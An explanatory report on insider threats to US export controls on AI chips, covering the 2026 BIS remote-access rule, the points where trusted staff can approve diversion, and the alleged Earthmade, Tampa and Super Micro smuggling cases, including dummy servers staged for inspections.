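# Insider threats to export controls and tracking of AI hardware

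## Export controls on AI chips and the people they depend on

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The United States applies them to the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, and to the servers that contain those processors. The American company Nvidia designs most of the processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules, issues the licences and enforces both. Its stated aim is to keep large amounts of computing power away from China and other countries under a US arms embargo, where armed forces and intelligence services could use it.

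The main way to break these controls is diversion, the delivery of controlled goods to someone other than the declared and permitted user. Officials cannot follow every server around the world, so the controls rely on trusted procedures, steps whose results others accept without repeating them. These include a customer's signed statement of who will use a machine and an inspector's report that the machine is where it should be, and each depends on a person. Someone who wants to defeat the controls can take a technical route and attack hardware, software, cryptography or signals. They can also take a human route and deceive, pay, pressure or recruit one of the people involved, or place someone of their own among them.

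### What the rules cover

Since October 2022, US companies have typically needed a BIS licence to sell chips above certain technical thresholds to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). In October 2023, BIS extended the requirement to chips going to third countries for an entity headquartered in China or Macau, so a Chinese company could not avoid the rule by taking delivery in Singapore.

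The rules were much less clear on whether a Chinese company could rent the same chips abroad. BIS had once advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recalls, and the 2023 wording did not mention rental. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ranks of chip importers, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

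BIS then loosened one part of the China controls. Since 13 January 2026, it has reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200, which is less advanced than the company's Blackwell chips, to Chinese buyers case by case instead of presuming refusal. According to Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, applicants must certify that the sale will not materially delay American orders and that total shipments to China will not exceed half of equivalent US shipments. They must also document downstream users and disclose prospective remote users, and the chips must pass through a US testing laboratory on the way. Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can audit promises about how the chips will be used once they are in China, where a buyer can redirect them and a shell company can hide the real user.

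The current rule on renting AI chips is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS issued it amid a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that is under US criminal investigation and says its business is lawful. In the announcement, BIS (2026) credited the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

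Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter has "knowledge" that the centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second, or roughly 16,000 units, so the threshold corresponds to about 750 H100s, or about 94 servers of eight chips each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that TechCrunch also arrived at about 750 chips.

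An operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing the work among networked sites, because "linked data centers" count together. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the control also applies to a data centre that starts such rentals after the chips are delivered, even if its owner took no part in the original purchase. Data centres that already provided such rentals have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, is exempt if the company files a report.

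The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. An exception covers buyers with a US headquarters or US ultimate parent, but exporters must report those sales monthly. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the report's required contents, including the parties and their parents, the destination, product, quantity and date. The rule also narrows when chip factories and packaging firms may vouch for the characteristics of chips they make for designers in certain countries.

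BIS also maintains that "for an entity" has always covered chips in a third country if a Chinese company was the buyer behind the sale or the main remote user, and it tells companies that read the phrase more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. If BIS is right, compliance staff approved violations when they cleared such deals in good faith, based on what looked like the agency's own advice.

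The rule is interim and open for public comment until 19 January 2027. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), dated 1 December, describes it as in force and reports that it also includes a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved entities. BIS's own summary and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) name only the five countries, so it is unclear whether the rule includes the Emirates requirement.

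### One server, from order to repair

Suppose that a data-centre company in Malaysia orders a server with eight Nvidia chips from an American manufacturer.

The order comes with an end-user statement, a signed declaration of who will use the machine, where and for what. Everyone who handles the sale later relies on this document to identify the end user. A director or purchasing manager signs it, and a broker may arrange the sale and pass the papers on. Either of them can name a company that will never use the server. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) summarises a November 2025 indictment in which US prosecutors allege something similar. They say that a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip industry placed orders, and that fake contracts pointed to users in Malaysia and Thailand.

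The manufacturer then screens its customer. Staff compare names with the Entity List, on which BIS puts foreign parties that it considers a risk, but this check misses parties that aren't listed. BIS issued an Affiliates Rule in September 2025 to bring in companies affiliated with listed ones, then paused it until 9 November 2026. Other checks require judgement. Morrison Foerster advises sellers to establish that a buyer has the power, cooling and floor space for what it orders, and to look out for payments from companies that don't appear in the shipping papers. A compliance officer who has never met the buyer will often rely on the sales manager who has, and who may earn more if the deal closes. The sales manager can vouch for a customer they know to be a front, and the compliance officer can mark an unresolved warning sign as resolved.

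Since November the manufacturer must also obtain information on the data centre's checks of its own clients, including whether Chinese or other restricted parties directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the law presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight. An American manufacturer's legal position may therefore depend on how carefully a data centre employee in Malaysia checked who owned a new client.

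It is unclear how much government help companies get with this work. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) finds that the Commerce Department is emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with industry. But according to BIS's *FY 2025 Annual Report*, which covers a slightly earlier period, the agency responded to 35,516 telephone and email inquiries, 4,755 more than in the previous year, though the number of replies is weak evidence of how useful they were.

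If the Malaysian company has no American parent, the manufacturer now needs a licence. A licensing officer at BIS reads an application that repeats the end-user statement and the seller's account of the buyer. The officer can approve a false application by believing it or by not checking it carefully. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that before the current administration "licenses were being rubber-stamped" (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He was defending his own record and asking for money, so the remark is better evidence of how the step can fail than of how often it did. Officials can visit a buyer before they decide, but they rarely do. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* counts 54 of these pre-licence checks for the whole year, across all kinds of goods. Licensing officers did not review ordinary sales to Malaysia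 until November 2026, so before then a false statement had to convince only the seller.

A freight forwarder, the firm that arranges transport, then handles the crate and the export papers, which give the product's classification, value and final recipient. Customs officers who do not open the crate rely on the papers. A forwarder's employee can pass on a description he knows is wrong, and a customs officer can release goods she should hold. In the Operation Gatekeeper case, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, workers in US warehouses allegedly put a fictitious brand on chips, and others allegedly described them as "adapters". One defendant has pleaded guilty, but the claims about the others are still allegations. Checks at this step do stop some goods, and BIS reported 705 detentions and 232 seizures in fiscal year 2025, again across all products.

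In Malaysia, someone signs for the crate and technicians install the server. The manufacturer uses the signature as proof of delivery, so a false one lets the seller treat the delivery as complete when the server has gone elsewhere.

Months later, an official may carry out an end-use check, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where and with whom the exporter declared them to be. The official is usually an export control officer from a US embassy, sometimes accompanied by officials of the host country. The visitor needs the site manager to open the doors and point out the right racks. That manager can present a dummy server, which is non-working equipment in place of the real machine, and a dishonest official could falsely report a satisfactory visit. Even an honest report describes only a single day. Checks do catch people, though. An August 2025 criminal complaint against two exporters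 in California includes, among its warning signs, a check in Singapore that their company failed.

The server then runs for years, and parts of it break. The manufacturer's support engineers see serial numbers, addresses and fault reports, so they are well placed to notice a machine in the wrong country. An engineer can help hide such a machine by recording the declared address for a repair made somewhere else. US rules forbid anyone to service an item they know was exported illegally. The data centre's account managers decide who rents the chips, and under the November rule a change of tenant can require a licence even if no hardware moves. Location verification, a technical check that a chip is in or near its declared place, could add evidence at this stage, but people would have to operate that system too.

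### How many checks BIS can make

In its 2026 budget request to Congress, BIS (2025) called end-use checks a "critical element" of its efforts. It completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year ending September 2025, including 1,786 after shipment. Export control officers stationed abroad carried out about 88 per cent of the checks.

Kessler told a House subcommittee in June 2025 that BIS had only 12 of these officers and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Twelve officers making 88 per cent of 1,840 checks would each make about 135 a year. By the spring of 2026 the baseline had risen to 25, which may include vacant posts, and BIS was asking for more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. With 25 officers, the same workload would still be about 65 checks each. The officers also check goods other than chips. GAO, the audit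 office of Congress, has examined the agency's end-use checks on exported firearms and lists "potential limitations" of the personnel who carry them out.

Most public figures on investigators inside the United States come from budget requests, which Congress may not fund in full. Kessler said in June 2025 that the 2026 budget would pay for nearly 200 enforcement agents across the country. He had asked for $303 million, but Congress enacted $235 million. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026) reports that amount and the next request, which is for $450 million and 1,077 positions, with nearly 290 additional agents. In July 2026 Kessler said investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026).

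The November rule adds to this workload. BIS must now decide on licences for five more countries, read monthly reports on the exempt sales, and judge whether data centre operators know who their tenants are. With so few inspectors, the accuracy of most declarations will depend on the honesty and care of the company employees who made them.

### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a person whose job or official position gives them trusted access to a control, whether in a company, an agency or a tracking system. The definition depends on access, regardless of loyalty, so a compliance officer who clears a false order is an insider whether she was deceived or bribed. The founder of a front company is usually not an insider, because nobody trusted him with a control, and his lie succeeds only if an insider accepts it. A purchasing manager at a real data centre who signs for machines that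 will go to somebody else is an insider, because the seller relies on her position.

Three questions are enough to classify a case. Who is the person, and what did their job let them approve, sign, see or change? How did someone get them to misuse that access? Which control failed as a result?

The second question has five possible answers. A *deceived* insider acts honestly on false information. A *paid* insider takes money for a particular act, such as signing a document or giving early warning of a visit. A *pressed* insider acts under a threat to a job, a relative or a business. A *recruited* insider has a continuing relationship with an outside party, such as an intelligence service, which can ask for different things at different times. A *placed* insider took the job in order to misuse it. Real cases mix these categories, since a recruiter may pay and a threat may follow the first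 payment. Owners and managers who break the rules for the profit on a sale are harder to classify, because nobody had to persuade them. They fit best under "paid", with the customer's money taking the place of a bribe.

The answer matters because the remedies differ. Training may help a clerk who fell for a forged document, but it will do nothing about a colleague who took the job under instructions. The third question is about the control itself. If one false signature was enough to release a server, the procedure is weak whatever the signer's reasons, and having a second person repeat the check independently could fix it.

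Writers on espionage usually attribute betrayals of trust to four motives: money, ideology, coercion and ego (MICE). Ideology covers political conviction and attachment to a country, coercion is pressure through threats, and ego includes vanity, resentment and the wish for recognition. An employee who is well paid and free of debt may therefore still be an insider threat.

The four motives fit export controls only in part, because they describe people who know what they are doing. They leave out people who are deceived, some of whom may believe they are helping someone else entirely. INSA's *Countering Insider Theft of National Security Technology* (2025), from an association of the US intelligence community and its contractors, notes that people recruited through social media and online games are often unaware that they are dealing with foreign intelligence officers. INSA also separates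 the recruitment of existing staff from "seeding operations", in which a foreign power places its own collectors in companies and university programmes. These collectors chose to work for the foreign power before they had any access to betray.

A person can also have several motives at once. INSA attributes most research theft from American universities to the hope of professional advancement in China's academic system. A professorship brings a salary, prestige and perhaps a sense of serving one's country, which covers three of the four headings. Coercion can target a whole firm, too. INSA describes Chinese law and market access as means of forcing foreign companies to train local counterparts and hand over intellectual property. An employee who complies may be following orders from a manager who sees no other way to stay in business. INSA's paper argues for stronger protection and concerns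 the theft of knowledge more than false export papers, so it does not measure how common any motive is among people who approve shipments.

Finally, outsiders tend to learn an insider's motive late, from seized messages or a confession, and some defendants never explain themselves. The insider's approval powers, however, are usually on record from the day of their appointment.

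## Honest staff deceived by false buyers: the Earthmade and Raymond cases

A smuggler with a convincing false customer may not need to corrupt anyone at the manufacturer, because sales and compliance staff can follow their procedures and still approve an order based on false papers. US prosecutors allege such schemes in two cases, one in Los Angeles and one in Tampa, Florida. The accused in both cases include the owner of a small reseller, a firm that buys hardware and sells it to the companies that will use it.

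### The charges against Greg Lui

Greg Lui owns Earthmade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. Federal agents arrested him on 1 October 2026 on an indictment dated 29 September. He faces one count each of smuggling, conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to commit money laundering. The servers in the case were allegedly worth more than $300 million (Justice Department, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026).

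Prosecutors say that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and several unnamed associates bought servers containing Nvidia A100 and H100 chips and exported them to Malaysia and Singapore, which did not require a licence at the time. Freight forwarders then allegedly took the servers on to China, a destination that did require one. The indictment alleges that the group gave manufacturers false documents naming users in permitted countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Prosecutors also say Lui knew that the real users were in China, according to the Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges*.

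The best-documented transaction is a January 2024 order for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, or roughly $282,000 each. A packing list showed them travelling from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. About two months later, an associate allegedly emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone on to a buyer in China. Press accounts do not accuse the official of anything, or explain why the official received the email or what he or she did about it. Earthmade allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024, so the payments continued for months after the email.

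It is less clear who ended up with the servers. An FBI official said in the Justice Department's announcement that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government, and the Los Angeles Times attributes the same claim to the indictment. But press reports describe only one sale in detail, and they identify that buyer only as based in China.

Lui pleaded not guilty on 5 October, according to *涉走私逾3億元AI產品去中國 華男不認罪 家屬痛哭* in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. Prosecutors wanted him held as a flight risk. His lawyer said Lui had known since 2025 that investigators were looking at an associate in New York, had expected to be drawn in, and had stayed. The judge allowed bail of about $1.5 million, secured on three properties.

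The maximum sentences add up to 50 years, but they are a poor guide to what a court would impose. Clough (2026), in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, reports that a defendant in the same federal district was sentenced in June to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China.

The alleged scale is large for a small firm, but there is a precedent in the Operation Gatekeeper case, in which Alan Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Justice Department, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about eight months.

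### The charges against Brian Raymond and three others

The Tampa case is much smaller. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) announced charges against Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen, who all lived in the United States. Prosecutors allege that from September 2023 to November 2025 the four conspired to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand without applying for a licence.

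Ho and Li owned Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that allegedly served as a front for buying the chips and never took part in a property deal. Raymond's electronics company in Alabama allegedly supplied chips to Ho and others. The Justice Department says the group lied about where the chips were going and received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China to fund the scheme. Maruccia reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that about $2 million went from Janford to Raymond's company.

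The indictment describes four exports. The first two allegedly delivered 400 A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which consisted of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and, separately, 50 H200s. The Justice Department says the H200s did not reach China and is seeking their forfeiture, although Maruccia reports that they did reach China.

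The number of counts varies a good deal among the four:

| Defendant | Conspiracy to violate export controls | Export violations | Smuggling | Conspiracy to launder money | Money laundering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Raymond | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Li | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Raymond did not respond to requests for comment, according to 256 Today's *Huntsville man arrested in scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*. Corvex, an AI cloud company he had listed as his employer, said it had no part in the alleged activities. It described him as a former consultant and said it had withdrawn a job offer.

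The case's current status is uncertain. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, a brief roundup from 1 December 2026, still presents Janford's role as an allegation and reports no plea or verdict for any of the four defendants. It mentions guilty pleas and judgments among its five cases but doesn't say which cases most of them came from, so the charges against one of the Tampa defendants may have been resolved.

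Raymond does not fit neatly among people who deceive insiders, because he may have been an insider himself. The indictment describes him as the sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia chips, and suppliers trust a distributor to know its customers. If the allegations are true, he was a paid insider, and the honest people were the US officials whom the group misled and perhaps the companies that sold to him.

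### Why a false end-user statement works

If the indictment is right, the 27 servers in the Lui case did go to Kuala Lumpur. The packing list gave the correct address for that leg of the journey, so a forwarder or customs officer who compared the crates with the papers would have found nothing wrong. The alleged lie was about what would happen to the servers afterwards, which nobody at the port in California could inspect. A delivery receipt from Malaysia would have made it more believable.

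The paperwork also appears to confirm the buyer's claims independently. A buyer names an end user in a signed statement, the seller copies the name into its order records, and the forwarder copies it into the shipping papers. A compliance officer who later compares these documents finds that they agree, but only because they all repeat the buyer's statement. Testing that statement would require information from another source, such as a call to the supposed data centre on a number that the buyer did not provide.

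When a sale goes through a reseller, the manufacturer's staff deal with an established American customer, and that customer deals with the foreign buyer. The reseller is the first to see anything odd in the buyer's behaviour and may have reason to keep quiet about it. A separate case over servers declared for Thailand may involve the same arrangement. Two of the three accused in that case appear to be executives of firms that supply IT systems, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*.

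Before the November 2026 rule, the seller's own staff were the main check on such sales, and some of them had a reason to accept the order. A salesperson on a 1 per cent commission would earn $76,000 from an order like Lui's for 27 servers. If they turn it down, they lose that money at once, and the customer may go to a competitor. If they accept and the servers end up in China, the discovery may come years later, after they have changed jobs, and the employer will face most of the consequences. Even an honest salesperson can therefore accept a weak explanation from the buyer. Public accounts of the two cases do not cover how the manufacturers paid their sales staff. In a case over B300 servers, however, prosecutors in Taiwan accuse sales managers of knowingly clearing a false order.

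### Knowledge, red flags and wilful blindness

US export law partly allows this reliance on the customer. Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, a supplement to the export regulations, sellers generally have no duty to check a customer's statements unless a red flag appears or a specific rule requires it. A red flag is a circumstance suggesting that the goods may be going to an improper user, use or destination. Examples in the guidance include a buyer who is reluctant to discuss the end use, a buyer who turns down routine installation, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination.

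Once a red flag appears, the seller must ask about it. If the answers don't resolve the concern, the guidance tells the seller to hold off on the sale or raise the matter with BIS. It also warns companies against "self-blinding", such as by telling sales staff to discourage customers from saying where a product will go. What one employee knows can count as the firm's knowledge.

Under the regulations, knowledge includes both certainty and "awareness of a high probability" that a fact is true. BIS can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them. A sales manager can therefore "know" that servers are bound for China even if nobody has told him.

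BIS can impose civil penalties for many violations without proving knowledge, so an honest mistake is not a complete defence, although it usually counts in the company's favour. But a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation, which courts generally take to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful.

Wilful blindness lets a court treat a person as knowing a fact that he deliberately avoided learning. The US Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The Court held that recklessness and negligence are not enough. In an export prosecution, wilful blindness can establish that a seller knew the destination, but the government must still prove that the seller knew the sale was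 illegal.

Suppose a compliance officer screens an order for a Malaysian data centre, finds no red flags and approves it. If the data centre is fictitious, she has made an honest mistake. If she notices that the delivery address is a forwarder's warehouse, asks why and receives a well-forged lease for a server hall, she has still been deceived, and her file shows that she asked. If she notices the address but forgets to follow it up, she is negligent. If she notices it, puts it out of her mind and approves the order, BIS could argue that she consciously disregarded it and therefore had knowledge. If she suspects that the servers are going to China and cancels a call to the data centre to avoid having this confirmed, she is wilfully blind in the Supreme Court's sense.

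Janford Realtor's purchases closely resemble a red flag on BIS's list, which gives the example of a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers. Here an estate agency was buying AI chips. Ho seems to have seen the problem, since he tried to change the name to "Janford AI Solutions Realty" in the May before his arrest, according to FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. But Raymond, the supplier prosecutors have named, is accused of knowingly taking part in the scheme, so he would not have needed the warning. A company further up the chain would have seen an order from an electronics distributor. Maruccia mentions other sellers, and if any of them dealt with Janford directly and honestly, they should have questioned the name.

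The warning signs at Earthmade were less obvious from outside. World Journal reports that Lui founded the company in 2021, the year his hotpot restaurant closed. BIS lists a customer with little business background as a red flag, which would justify questions about a multimillion-dollar order, though many honest resellers are new and small. The payments from shipping companies were more revealing, since carriers don't normally pay for the goods they carry. Earthmade and its bank could see these payments, but the manufacturer probably could not.

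The presumption of knowledge in the November 2026 rule goes further, because missing information about a data centre's clients now counts against the seller even if nothing looks suspicious.

### Whether manufacturers' employees took part

The announced charges in the two cases do not name any employee of Nvidia, Hewlett Packard Enterprise or another manufacturer. In the Lui case, prosecutors allege that manufacturers received false documents, which suggests that they see the manufacturers as deceived. Reports of Lui's plea in October and the EconoTimes roundup in December do not mention any later charge against a manufacturer's employee.

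That does not show that the staff were honest or careful. An employee who ignored a warning sign might go uncharged because the evidence is too weak or because he is helping the investigation. Prosecutors have not publicly identified Lui's associates, and *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) notes that they did not name the server manufacturer either. By contrast, the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges against people inside a manufacturer, including a co-founder of Super Micro, who has pleaded not guilty.

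Nvidia defended its controls after both sets of arrests. In 2025 a spokesman called them "rigorous" and said they extended to sales of older chips on the secondary market. After Lui's arrest, the company said its work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Nvidia did not say whether its own checks had caught either scheme. The manufacturers' sales files could show what staff asked before approving the orders and what answers they accepted, but those files are not public.

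## A company founder accused of diverting servers: the Super Micro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside contractor with conspiring to divert the company's servers to China. Super Micro, also written Supermicro, is a Californian manufacturer that builds servers with Nvidia's chips. Unlike the accused in the Earthmade and Tampa cases, who bought or resold other companies' hardware, two of the three accused here worked for the manufacturer and allegedly deceived their colleagues.

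### The alleged route to China

The most senior defendant, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, was 71 when he was charged. He was Super Micro's senior vice president of business development and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office, according to *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, but the company called him a sales manager in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer".

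Each man faced three counts: conspiracy to violate the main export control statute, conspiracy to smuggle goods out of the United States and conspiracy to defraud the government. The export count carries up to 20 years in prison and the others up to five years each.

Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. The two men allegedly directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its own facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes to ship to China. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a licence to send them there.

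Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. The U.S. Attorney's Office says that at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. It gave no diversion figure for any other period, though news reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled servers. At the price of about $282,000 per H100 server in the Lui case, $510 million would buy around 1,800 servers, and $2.5 billion would buy nearly 9,000. The real numbers may be lower, because the indictment also covers servers with the newer and more expensive B200 chip.

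The alleged scheme began around October 2023, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw was then rebuilding his position at the company. He had co-founded it in 1993 and resigned from all his posts in 2018 after an internal investigation related to its accounting. He returned as an adviser in 2021, became a full-time executive in 2022 and rejoined the board in December 2023, as Gerut (2026) recounts in *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*. The directors who restored his access knew he had left after an investigation, although the accounting investigation is not evidence that he diverted anything.

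### What Liaw and Chang could do from inside

An outside buyer with forged papers has to get past a compliance team that has no reason to trust him. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes an alleged attempt that failed. Prosecutors say three men ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, using false end-user certificates that named buyers in Thailand. One company's compliance controls stopped the sale, and a later order for 500 servers also fell through. A lawyer for one of the men declined to comment on the charges.

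People inside the manufacturer allegedly helped Company-1, starting with getting access to the servers. Nvidia's best chips have been scarce, so a server manufacturer has to decide which customers to supply first. A senior vice president of business development can recommend an unfamiliar company in Southeast Asia to colleagues as a valuable customer, which gives it a better chance of being supplied than if it asked on its own.

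Even so, Liaw apparently needed other people at Super Micro to agree to the shipments. Prosecutors say that the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false records to get the allocations approved inside Super Micro.

According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment, the compliance team responded to Company-1's growing purchases by putting holds on shipments and starting audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to get the holds removed. Chang also allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre capacity for the servers it was buying.

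On this account, the compliance staff roughly followed BIS's guidance for sellers by noticing a red flag, holding the goods and asking questions. But two of the managers working to satisfy the staff had allegedly arranged the sales. Unlike an outside buyer, who has to guess which document will satisfy the seller, a manager can find out which doubt is delaying a shipment and produce a document that resolves it.

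The compliance staff also had to weigh the consequences of refusing an order. Company-1 provided about 5 per cent of Super Micro's revenue from 2024 to 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). An officer who kept its orders on hold would have been delaying that revenue against the wishes of a founder who sat on the board and owned 2.6 per cent of the shares. The published accounts of the charges include no accusation that Liaw threatened anyone, but staff may give way to a person in his position without being threatened.

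If the allegations are true, Liaw and Chang were paid insiders. Jay Clayton, then the US attorney in Manhattan, said the defendants had acted "to drive sales and generate revenues". The compliance staff were deceived insiders, except perhaps the "friendly" auditor. Sun is harder to classify because, although he was a Super Micro contractor, his alleged role was mostly that of a broker, which did not depend on the company trusting him with a control.

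Liaw also had a lot of money at stake. Super Micro's shares fell by more than a quarter after the indictment, wiping out about $6 billion in market value, according to ServerNews' *Соучредитель Supermicro с соучастником отрицают участие в контрабанде ИИ-чипов NVIDIA в Китай*. His 2.6 per cent share of that loss would be about $156 million on paper. A stake that large may give an owner a reason to protect the company, but it also gives him a reason to increase sales, because his shares gain value when sales grow.

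### Dummy servers at two inspections

Super Micro audited Company-1's purchases in August 2025, about three months after the $510 million worth of servers had allegedly left for China. Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of dummy copies of Super Micro's machines at the places where Company-1 supposedly stored its purchases. The U.S. Attorney's Office published photographs of some of the dummies in a warehouse Company-1 had rented.

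In December 2025, the Commerce Department carried out its own end-use check, and the defendants allegedly reused some of the same replicas. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked them, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on the boxes and replicas, and put the replicas back into Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed the work. Sun also made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to The Indian Express's report on the indictment.

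Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the stickers came off the real servers, while the U.S. Attorney's Office mentions only that the two men removed and attached them. An inspector could have compared every number on genuine stickers with Super Micro's sales records and found no mismatch, but might have spotted copied stickers by looking at them closely.

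The inspection had the same weakness whether the stickers were genuine or good copies. A manufacturer gives each server its own serial number, so an inspector with a list can count off thousands of machines without testing any of them. But the sticker bearing that number is only glued on, so reading it doesn't confirm that the server is in the warehouse. To confirm that, someone would have had to switch the machine on and read the identity stored in its electronics, which a non-working replica could not have supplied.

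The people under inspection allegedly prepared the site themselves. Company-1 had rented the warehouse, and the preparations depended on knowing that a visit was coming. Some warning is hard to avoid because officials need the site's staff to let them in. BIS had at most a few dozen export control officers to cover the world, so the visiting officer may never have seen the building before.

The company audit in August and the government inspection in December involved the same buyer and some of the same replicas, and Company-1 chose what the visitors saw both times. The two checks were therefore not independent confirmation that the servers were there. An officer reassured in December by the clean August audit would have been counting the same deception twice.

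Even if the boxes looked convincing, an inspector should have asked why the servers were still in them. AI servers lose value as newer chips come out, so a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them normally wants to put them to work. Any server that Company-1 had received in the spring and still kept in a box in December had been idle for more than six months. The delay could have been innocent. In May 2026, Super Micro itself blamed a fall in quarterly revenue on customers whose power and networks were not ready, according to Al Bayan's *خديعة الـ 2.5 مليار دولار*. An inspector could have asked Company-1 where it planned to install the machines and then visited that site, though the false leases might have helped Company-1 name a location.

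It is also unclear whether the December deception worked. Gerut, reporting on the arrests, describes the replicas as fooling the Commerce Department, but the U.S. Attorney's Office refers only to "an attempt to pass an inspection" and does not say what the officer concluded. The indictment followed about three months later. Investigators may have become suspicious before the visit or because of it.

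The hair-dryer scene accurately shows one inspection, but there is no public estimate of how often buyers stage what BIS's inspectors see. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* goes further and calls the scene the most precise image yet of how American export controls work in practice.

### The buyer and Nvidia's part

Press reports have identified the buyer, Company-1, as OBON, a company in Thailand. The March indictment neither names nor charges the company, and no court has ruled on the identification. Tom's Hardware reports that the servers went from a Thai corporation to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, which denies receiving banned Nvidia hardware. The summary of the charges from the U.S. Attorney's Office refers only to "customers" in China, so it neither supports nor contradicts the claim about Alibaba.

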